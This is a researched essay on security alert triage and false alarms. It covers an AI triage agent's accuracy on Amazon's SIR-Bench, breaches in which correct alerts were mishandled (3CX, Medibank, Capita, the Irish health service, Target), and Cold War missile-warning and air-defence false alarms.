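*SIR-Bench* gives better evidence because its creators knew the right answers. Engineers at Amazon Web Services took 129 patterns from past security incidents and re-enacted them with variations in real cloud accounts, producing 794 cases. An AI agent then searched each case's logs and decided whether an attack had occurred.

The agent caught 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%). It rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms, though the published results for individual types of case together imply about 69%.

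The results depended on what the logs recorded. The agent rejected 83% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files. The logs covered actions in the cloud account but not the programs running on each machine, so the agent often could not establish that a file was harmless, and more reasoning would not have helped much.

Amazon compares these results with the human baseline given earlier, in which analysts correctly identified 85–90% of attacks and 70–80% of false alarms. If those figures were reliable, the agent would be clearly better than the analysts at telling attacks from false alarms, with a d′ of about 2.5 against 1.6 to 2.1. But the comparison is very weak. No analysts worked on the 794 cases. The human figures come from unspecified "SOC operational data", and Amazon doesn't say how many analysts or alerts they cover, or how anyone knew which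 attacks the analysts had missed. Amazon was also testing its own agent. And if the agent's true rejection rate is 69%, it falls just below the human range for false alarms instead of inside it.

Attacks made up 60% of the cases, far more than in a normal queue. Applied to the earlier example of 3,018 daily alerts, of which 18 are real, the agent's published error rates would give these results:

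- It would close about 2,200 false alarms and one real attack every two days.
- It would leave about 815 alerts for people, of which only 2% would be real.
- Reading those would take nine analysts instead of 32.
- A lone analyst reading 96 of them at random would catch about 1.9 attacks a day instead of 0.5.

An understaffed SOC would therefore benefit greatly, even though nearly all the alerts left for its analysts would still be false. A SOC that already had 32 analysts would save most of their time but catch slightly fewer attacks. Real-world false alarms may also be harder to reject than Amazon's, because Amazon's engineers made sure that each one contained clear evidence of an innocent cause. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, the cause of 24% of alerts remained unknown.

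The agent often reached the right decision without finding all the evidence. According to the published total, it found on average 41.9% of the facts that engineers expected a thorough investigation to add to the alert. That is also the figure for its best type of case, so the true average must be lower, and the individual results suggest about 34%. An analyst who reviews the agent's verdict from its report alone may be missing more than half of the relevant facts.

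### More false alarms, or a larger share of them?

AI has certainly increased the number of alerts and reports, including false ones. At curl, however, the share of reports that were false fell as the number of reports rose. The table combines Stenberg's figures for early 2025 with those for April and May 2026, taking "more than one report a day" as seven a week.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
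|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Share that were not vulnerabilities | 95% | about 84% |
| Reports a week that were not vulnerabilities | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Genuine vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The share of false reports fell, but the maintainers had to reject three times as many of them and fix about 11 times as many genuine flaws. Many of the "false" reports in 2026 also pointed to ordinary bugs that needed fixing.

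Coding agents have barely changed the share of false alerts in SOCs so far. AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of Intezer's data. If 90% of all other alerts were false, adding the AI-related ones would raise the overall share to 90.04%. The effect could grow quickly, because AI-related alerts increased 685% in four months, or about 67% a month. Another three months at that pace would multiply their number by almost five.

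Automatic triage offsets some of the growth, but perhaps not all. If Intezer's system closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts every month, the alerts left open in June would still outnumber all of February's AI-related alerts by about 44%.

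## Breaches in which people dismissed or delayed a correct alert

Security software raised correct alerts before five large breaches, but the organisations mishandled them. The phone-software company 3CX was the only one whose main failure was clearly a wrong judgement about the alert itself. At the other four, alerts went unanswered for days or weeks, or reached people who lacked the training or tools to respond.

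### Judged and wrongly dismissed: 3CX

In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea hid malicious code in updates to 3CX's desktop calling app. The updates carried 3CX's valid digital signature, which normally shows that a program is genuine. On 22 March, customers who used the endpoint detection tool SentinelOne began to receive alerts about the app. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* reports that one customer asked on 3CX's customer forum whether anyone else had the same alerts and listed what SentinelOne had detected, including code injected into another program's memory. Other customers had received them too, and some added exceptions so that the app could run.

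3CX's support staff first replied on 28 March, telling customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer said 3CX should do this itself, but support answered that there were too many antivirus companies to call. The security company CrowdStrike exposed the attack the next day. 3CX's *Security incident update* dates the first report 3CX received to 29 March, a week after its customers' first posts.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security tools flagged the app quite often, so "we didn't take it that seriously". Staff did upload the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of the programs flagged it. They repeated the check a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a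 false positive* (2023).

The antivirus scans added little evidence because they mainly showed that nobody had yet recognised the file as malicious, whereas SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did while running. A clean scan was likely whether the app was safe or contained new malware. Elastic reported that the malware waited about seven days before fetching its harmful code, so running the app briefly might not have helped either. SentinelOne's engineers could have told 3CX exactly which behaviour had triggered the alerts.

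Customers who added exceptions for the app were also overriding a correct alert. TechTarget reported that SentinelOne automatically blocked the app for about a week before the attack became public, so these customers gave up some protection. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where its staff report customers' alerts to the companies whose products raised them.

### Left unanswered: Medibank

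Medibank is a large Australian health insurer. In June 2024 Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), took it to court over a breach that affected about 9.7 million people. OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024) contains allegations rather than findings. The case was still before the court in October 2025, according to *Landmark privacy penalty* (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025).

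The regulator alleges that an intruder stole a contractor's password and logged in to Medibank's network around 23 August 2022. Over the next two days, Medibank's endpoint detection tool sent several alerts to an IT security email address. The regulator says that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly triaged or escalated them, and that they mishandled further alerts in the following weeks. On 11 October, 48 days after the first alerts, Medibank's security team began investigating following a high-severity alert about a different step in the attack. The intruder copied about 520 gigabytes of data between late August and mid-October.

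The filing does not establish whether anyone opened the August alerts. "Not appropriately triaged" could describe an unread email or an alert that somebody closed after a glance. The regulator's list of reasonable precautions covers both possibilities, with a first review of every alert from the tool and regular checks of the reviewers' work for false positives and false negatives.

### Too few people to respond: Capita

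In 2023 an intruder stole data about 6.7 million people from Capita, which runs pension schemes and other services for British employers and public bodies. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Capita £14 million, and the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the most detailed timeline of the five cases. The attack began when an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious script.

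| Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (08:00 on 22 March) | Capita's endpoint tool raises a high-priority alert |
| 50 minutes | An automatic notice tells the SOC that it has missed its response target |
| 4 hours 21 minutes | The intruder logs in to another machine with an administrator's account |
| 29 hours | The tool detects malware collecting passwords from the laptop's browsers |
| 58 hours | The SOC isolates the laptop |
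| Just over 7 days | The intruder begins copying data out of the network |
| Almost 9 days | The intruder launches ransomware |

The alert was easy to understand. It included the phrases "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation", the laptop's address and the name of the written procedure to follow. The ICO concluded that isolating the laptop within one hour, or four at the latest, would probably have prevented the theft. Capita's target for such alerts was one hour, close to the average for 16 comparable services. But it often had only one analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size.

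Capita disputed part of this account. It said that its endpoint tool had stopped the script automatically, and that the SOC had raised a ticket to have the laptop taken off the network because it could not do this itself straight away. The ICO pointed out that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned the automatic action, and that the script had already downloaded two more hacking tools. If Capita's version is right, somebody dealt with the alert early but could not contain the attack; otherwise, the response was delayed. Neither version suggests that an analyst judged the alert false.

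The tool's "high" rating may have contributed to the delay. The ICO argued that the tool should have raised the alert to "critical" once it identified the downloaded malware, which criminals often use before deploying ransomware. An analyst working through alerts in order of priority would then have reached it sooner.

### Too little expertise: the Irish health service

On 14 May 2021, ransomware hit the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted about 80% of their IT systems. Over half of the country's hospitals cancelled some outpatient appointments. In the HSE's independent review (2021), the consultancy PwC traced the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that a staff member had opened on 18 March.

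On 31 March, antivirus software detected two hacking tools on that person's computer, Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, both common in ransomware attacks. The HSE had set the software to monitor rather than block, so the commands ran. The intruder then did little for five weeks, which gave the HSE time to respond, but nobody opened an investigation.

The intruder reached the HSE's servers on 7 May. On 12 May, the HSE's security supplier escalated alerts on two servers and asked for full scans, which HSE staff ran the same day. On 13 May, the supplier warned that alerts on at least 16 systems had gone unhandled since 7 May. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. The ransomware ran at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

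HSE staff responded quickly to both of the supplier's warnings, but neither response suited the problem. The intruder was using stolen administrator accounts, and restarting a server does not stop an intruder from using them.

HSE staff also clearly misjudged one report of suspicious traffic. A hospital on the same network had noticed the traffic and asked the HSE about two internet addresses. The staff took the traffic seriously and found that the addresses belonged to the HSE's own servers, but they concluded that the hospital was the source of the activity, when it was coming from the HSE.

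PwC blamed the HSE's lack of preparation. The HSE had no trained analysts to investigate antivirus alerts, nobody watched the antivirus system around the clock, and no senior manager was responsible for cybersecurity. The three teams with security duties had the equivalent of 15 full-time staff for more than 70,000 devices. Two of the staff were students, and most had backgrounds in general IT.

### Three organisations that faced the same intruder

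Because the attack spread through a shared network, PwC could also describe how other Irish organisations handled alerts about it.

- **Hospital A.** Antivirus software detected and deleted malware on several systems on 11 May. The hospital investigated anyway. It hired incident responders the next day, reset 4,500 passwords and tightened its firewall. The intruder looked through some files there, but did not encrypt its systems.
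- **Hospital C.** Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on two systems on 10 May. The hospital asked its security supplier whether to worry, and the supplier replied that the risk was low because the software had dealt with the threat. In fact, the software had failed to quarantine the files. The hospital did not investigate, and the ransomware ran there four days later.
- **The Department of Health.** Its security supplier warned of a possible attack on 13 May. The department called in incident responders, who installed better detection tools on most of its systems. These blocked the ransomware almost everywhere.

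Hospitals A and C both had reason to think their antivirus software had removed the threat. Hospital A still asked how the malware had got in and where else it might be. Those questions remain open even after a successful deletion, because deleting one file doesn't remove other malware or stop an attacker from using any stolen passwords.

A similar problem occurred in Nevada in 2025. In May, a state employee downloaded a fake administration tool that installed a hidden backdoor, giving the intruder a way to return. Antivirus software quarantined the tool on 26 June, but the backdoor stayed active and a ransomware attack followed, according to the state investigation quoted by The Record. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, from the Governor's Technology Office, describes the state's plans for a central SOC and a single endpoint detection system. Nevada cannot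 count as a case of wrong dismissal, because the quarantine was the software's action and does not show what any analyst decided.

Capita also relied on a clean antivirus scan when it returned the infected laptop to the network on 28 March. By then, the intruder had held an administrator's account for six days. Capita's written procedure was for analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish whether anyone had looked beyond the laptop.

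At 3CX and Hospital C, people dismissed one tool's correct alert because they accepted a mistaken all-clear based on another tool, or on another function of the same tool. Each decision combined both kinds of override error. They needed to compare what each tool had examined. Training analysts to doubt machines in general would not fix this, since these people already doubted one tool's output.

### Target, where the reason is unknown

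In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack.

Target's malware detection system, FireEye, raised an urgent alert on 30 November, when thieves installed software for moving stolen data out of the network, and again when they updated it around midnight on 2 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not react, and it had not let FireEye delete malware automatically. Data began leaving the network on 2 December, and Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice ten days later.

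An analyst who opened the FireEye alerts could have found strong evidence of theft, because the system had identified where the malware would send the data. However, the alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", which did not indicate how serious they were.

The Senate report does not establish why nobody acted. It relied on press articles and outside experts, and Target had not finished its own forensic investigation. Its account of the alerts comes from one magazine, *Bloomberg Businessweek*. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the committee that the company was re-examining "the judgments that were made at that time", as quoted in Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014). His statement suggests that somebody made a decision about the warnings, but it does not show whether that person thought the warnings were false, thought they were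 minor or left them for later.

### Was the number of alerts to blame?

| Breach | From the first known alert | Main failure | Role of alert volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX | 7 days until the attack became public | Wrong judgement | The chief executive said that similar flags were frequent |
| Medibank (alleged) | 48 days until an investigation | Alerts unread or poorly triaged | Not mentioned in the public parts of the filing |
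| Capita | 58 hours until isolation | Too few staff | Capita blamed a surge in alerts, but the regulator rejected this |
| Irish health service | 44 days until the ransomware | Too little expertise | Not among PwC's 13 findings on preparation |
| Target | About two weeks until the Justice Department's warning | Unknown | Senate staff suggested it as a possibility |

None of the five cases includes an official finding that an analyst examined a correct alert and dismissed it because there were too many others. For Target, the Senate Commerce Committee says only that staff might have seen the alert as a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". It doesn't say how many alerts Target received or how many were false.

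Capita is the only case with data to test whether alert volume explains the delay. The company told the regulator, the ICO, that its SOC had been handling far more alerts than usual. In the first three weeks of March 2023, the SOC received twice as many high-priority alerts a day as its recent average, and 22% more alerts overall. But it answered 25% of the high-priority alerts within an hour that month, compared with 19% in January, when there were fewer. The ICO concluded that the surge could not explain the delay. It also noted that no critical alerts were open at the time that could have diverted the analyst's attention.

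The SOC was still overloaded, because one analyst per shift could not keep up even in normal months. This delayed the alert, but there is no evidence that it led anyone to misjudge the alert. Better judgement would have helped little while the alert was in the queue, but more analysts or automatic isolation could have stopped the intruder within the four hours available.

At 3CX, Galea described a history of false alarms about one product, rather than a queue too long to read. The junior analysts in the Dutch SOC also dismissed a real malware alert because earlier alerts of that type had been false. A company could get into the habit of dismissing alerts this way even if it received only a few a month.

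False alarms may have played a larger part than the official findings show. Timestamps and staff rotas show how long an alert went unanswered, but not what people expected it to contain. If Medibank's staff had stopped reading a mailbox because it was always full of harmless alerts, the records could look the same as if nobody had been responsible for it.

### Why breaches cannot give an error rate

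Correct dismissals rarely leave a public record, because nobody commissions an inquiry when no breach has occurred. In the week that the 3CX attack came to light, Microsoft Defender wrongly classified many links to the video-call service Zoom as malicious. Ullrich, of the SANS Technology Institute, contrasted the two events to show how hard it is for security teams to tell real warnings from false ones. Many teams presumably dismissed the Zoom alerts correctly.

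Successful investigations are nearly as hard to find. The clearest case here of people questioning an apparent all-clear is Hospital A, which investigated malware that its software had already deleted. The case is public only because other organisations on the same network failed to stop the attack.

Because of this selection, counting breaches cannot show how often analysts are wrong. Suppose one SOC is alerted to 100 attacks and dismisses one, while another is alerted to two and dismisses one. If each dismissed attack leads to a public breach, each SOC will have one breach, although the first dismissed 1% of its attacks and the second 50%. Breach reports would also leave out every false alarm that either SOC dismissed correctly.

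The five breaches are not typical even of cases in which an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert. Regulators and parliaments investigate cases that harm many people, so they are unlikely to examine a dismissed alert if the attack caused no harm. Investigators also work back from the damage, so they know from the start which alert mattered, whereas the analyst saw it among others that looked similar.

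The ICO partly avoided this problem by examining Capita's response times over the six months before the attack as well as its handling of one alert. This showed that the delay was normal for Capita's SOC. To measure the analysts' accuracy too, the ICO would have had to reopen alerts they had closed in those months.

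## False alarms in missile warning and air defence

Between 1960 and 1995, people in American, Soviet and Russian warning centres rejected at least five false warnings of nuclear attack. But air-defence crews mistook an airliner in 1988 and two friendly military aircraft in 2003 for attackers and shot them down, killing 293 people. For most of these cases, official inquiries or declassified records show what the people involved could see and how long they had to decide.

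### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 an American radar that had been in service for five days at Thule, in Greenland, mistook the rising Moon for a missile. The radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and a missile would pass through both. According to the US Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

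NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. This evidence came from the radar that raised the alarm, not from a second sensor. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, also judged the alarm false. Time also helped, because the Moon took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one. The radar gave about 15 minutes' warning, so a real missile would have landed by then.

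Later versions of the story are more dramatic. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) describes signals of a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9%. But *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a press article about another false alarm just over a year later, described the earlier warning as involving only one missile. Wainstein and colleagues call it "a potential missile threat".

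Engineers then stopped echoes from the Moon from reaching the computer, much as a SOC adds an exclusion to a detection rule. Passing vehicles, maintenance equipment and satellites caused further false alarms, and the engineers dealt with each cause in turn.

### Test data at NORAD, 1979

By 1979 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a missile's rocket engine and radars that tracked the missile itself. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this combination an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

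On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, attributed the false alarm to a simulated attack that had entered the live computers during testing. Nobody established exactly how this happened. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

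Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some sensors, and officers there noticed discrepancies within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that a conference of the command posts rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack.

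Accounts differ on how far the military reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, gives a similar account. Brown had better access to the records, but he was defending his own department's system.

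NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre.

### A faulty chip, 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious false alarm. NORAD continually sent messages to other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. On 3 June 1980 the chip began replacing some zeros with twos. The timings below come from Hart and Goldwater and from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

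| Time since the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m.) | SAC's screen shows two missiles from submarines, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 32 minutes | The command posts end their conference |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

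Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post disbelieved the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the missile counts on their screens followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different counts. At one point the Pentagon's screen indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

The officers could easily check the sensors because their data appeared on the same boards as the false warning. But NORAD could not see the messages it was sending, and its own screens never showed an attack. Engineers later gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the line checks.

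The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC started its engines again, but ended the alert after 17 minutes instead of 33. Experience had probably made the officers quicker to doubt the screen, which was useful on 6 June but could have been dangerous in a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

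Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have come closer to believing a false warning than the officers did. According to former CIA director Robert Gates's memoir, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called a third time to say that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's recollection, so the details are uncertain.

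Judgements of the danger also varied. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

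### Thousands of routine warnings

The famous alarms were a tiny fraction of what warning officers handled. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that command posts held to evaluate unusual data.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| On a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
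| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 3,850 conferences in 18 months, or about seven a day. Many concerned natural heat sources that looked like a rocket. The Soviet Union also carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). Officers usually dismissed these quickly because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless.

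One of the four threat assessment conferences involved real missiles. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched several from near the Kuril Islands for training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible landing area of one missile at first included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, when tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A SOC would class this alert as a benign trigger, because the launch was real but was not an attack.

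### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker near Moscow, told superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

The warning came when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack, according to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). A secret American review from 1990, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put relations "on a hair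 trigger".

Petrov had some reasons to doubt the alert at the time. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he helped maintain the warning software and that the system had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch, according to the interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so the lack of confirmation in the first few minutes was weak evidence that the alert was false.

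Petrov did not know what had caused the alarm. Investigators took six months to find that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches, according to TIME. That night, Petrov thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, and he was never completely sure that it was false. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled realising only 23 minutes later that there had been no attack.

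His accounts of his motives also conflict. He told *TIME* that he hadn't wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war, but he told the *Los Angeles Times* that he'd had no time to think about that because he had to decide how far to trust the computer. Both interviews took place decades later, so neither is a reliable record of his reasoning.

Some specialists dispute that the world was minutes from war. The Soviet Union had mainly prepared its forces to survive a nuclear attack and then retaliate, so a satellite warning alone would probably not have led to a launch. If so, Petrov's decision was reasonable even if the alarm was as likely to be real as false. If he had dismissed a real attack, his country could still have retaliated, whereas a false report of an attack would have reached leaders who already feared one.

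Petrov believed that another officer would have passed on the warning. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, the correct override depended on who happened to be on duty that night.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators. The Illinois SOC described earlier had a similar problem when other departments ran scanners without telling its analysts.

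The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable link to Russia's nuclear command, for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Svalbard. The physicist Geoffrey Forden argued in *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001) that Russia's satellites also provided reassurance by showing no launches from US missile bases.

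Russia has published no equivalent of the Senate report on the 1980 alarms, and much of this account depends on Yeltsin's statement and later interviews. It is unclear how seriously Russian commanders took the warning or whether anyone recommended a response. The case shows that a false alarm reached a head of state, but it is weak evidence about how well anyone judged the alarm.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

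Patriot is an American air-defence system that largely automatically detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew checked by sending an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. A missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply could not tell the crew which it was.

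The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry found several causes besides the missing reply:

- Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were very broad.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.
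- Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who thought a missile was about to hit them.

On 2 April, the Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 jet as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said Patriot's operating methods were a poor fit for this war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which call for fast automatic responses. In Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

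This is another example of the base-rate problem. Patriot batteries shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions flown, but real threats were so rare that two of the 11 targets they fired at, or 18%, were friendly.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. Unlike Patriot, the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded correct information about the aircraft's behaviour.

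The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared Aegis's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. Shortly before the captain, Will Rogers, fired, they reported its altitude as about 7,800 feet, when it was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing.

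One sailor also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, though the airliner never sent it. The inquiry concluded that the sailor's equipment was probably still pointed at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, and had picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. The crew therefore had what seemed to be independent evidence of an attack.

The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and American intelligence had warned of possible attacks. A year earlier, 37 sailors had died on the American frigate *Stark* when it failed to defend itself against two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft. Fogarty's report used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they expected.

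Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on spoken reports, and the ship's large screens did not clearly show whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American military officer, reviewed the inquiry and recommended better displays of such vital information.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless. The comparison is imperfect because the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading so directly towards it. Still, it suggests that each captain's decision depended on his situation as well as on the information available.

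Advice to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to pay more attention to their ship's data.

### What a SOC analyst shares with these officers

| Case | Evidence to check the alarm | Expectation of attack | Time to decide | Freedom to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | No predicted impact points, from the same radar | General Cold War fear | About 15 minutes | Yes |
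| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | Satellites and radars, immediately | General Cold War fear | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Radar, but only later | High | Under 30 minutes | Probably |
| Norway, 1995 | The rocket's path, and probably satellites | Low | Minutes | Briefly |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A radio challenge, with no reply | High | About 1 minute | Very little |
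| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct height and civilian code | High | Under 4 minutes | Very little |
| SOC analyst | Often, in other logs | Low | Seconds or minutes per alert | Often |

The people who made the fatal mistakes expected an attack, had very little time and feared that waiting would kill them. These conditions occurred together, and there are only a few cases, so we can't tell which mattered most.

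In the 1979 and 1980 false alarms, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check the alerts against the sensor readings they had in front of them. A security analyst may have to search for the right records. An AI's verdict can be harder still to check. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct.

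**Prior expectation.** Analysts see so many false alarms that they are more likely to interpret a real attack as something harmless, which is the opposite of the *Vincennes* crew's problem. The officers who handled seven warning conferences a day were more like the analysts.

An analyst has less time to read each alert than most of these officers had to judge an alarm, but a slow intrusion leaves more time to correct a mistake. The comparison with Patriot is closest when an intruder can steal data within minutes.

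People have more time to check an alert when they can respond with a step that is easy to reverse. SAC started its bombers' engines before anyone knew whether the 1980 warning was true, because crews could easily switch them off. It could also recall bombers in the air, but not missiles. Isolating a suspicious laptop similarly gives an analyst more time to investigate. Patriot's crew had no such intermediate step, because they could not recall the missile once they had fired it.

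The biggest difference between these cases and a SOC is how much attention each alarm gets. On 3 June 1980, several command posts spent half an hour on one false alarm, and specialists then spent weeks looking for the cause. Analysts at the Illinois SOC had about 13 seconds per alert. At half an hour per alert, an analyst would finish 16 in an eight-hour shift. These cases therefore show how people can judge an alarm when they have help and can concentrate on it, but a SOC could provide those conditions for only a few of its alerts.

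### Why famous overrides do not show reliability

None of the alarms in the table came from a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have avoided all the mistakes, including the shooting down of Flight 655. That officer would also have been right in all 3,850 conferences at the American command posts. These records therefore cannot show how often people would recognise a real attack.

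In 1980, Hart and Goldwater thought the officers had handled the false data well, but asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. The false alarms could not show this, but exercises with simulated attacks can provide some evidence, as planted attacks can in a security operations centre (SOC).

Five correct decisions are little evidence, even about false alarms. If officers wrongly upheld 45% of such alarms, they would still have a 5% chance of getting five right in a row. The real uncertainty is greater because these five are not a random sample. Petrov is famous because he was right to doubt the alarm. Similarly, wrongly dismissed security alerts become public when they lead to breaches.

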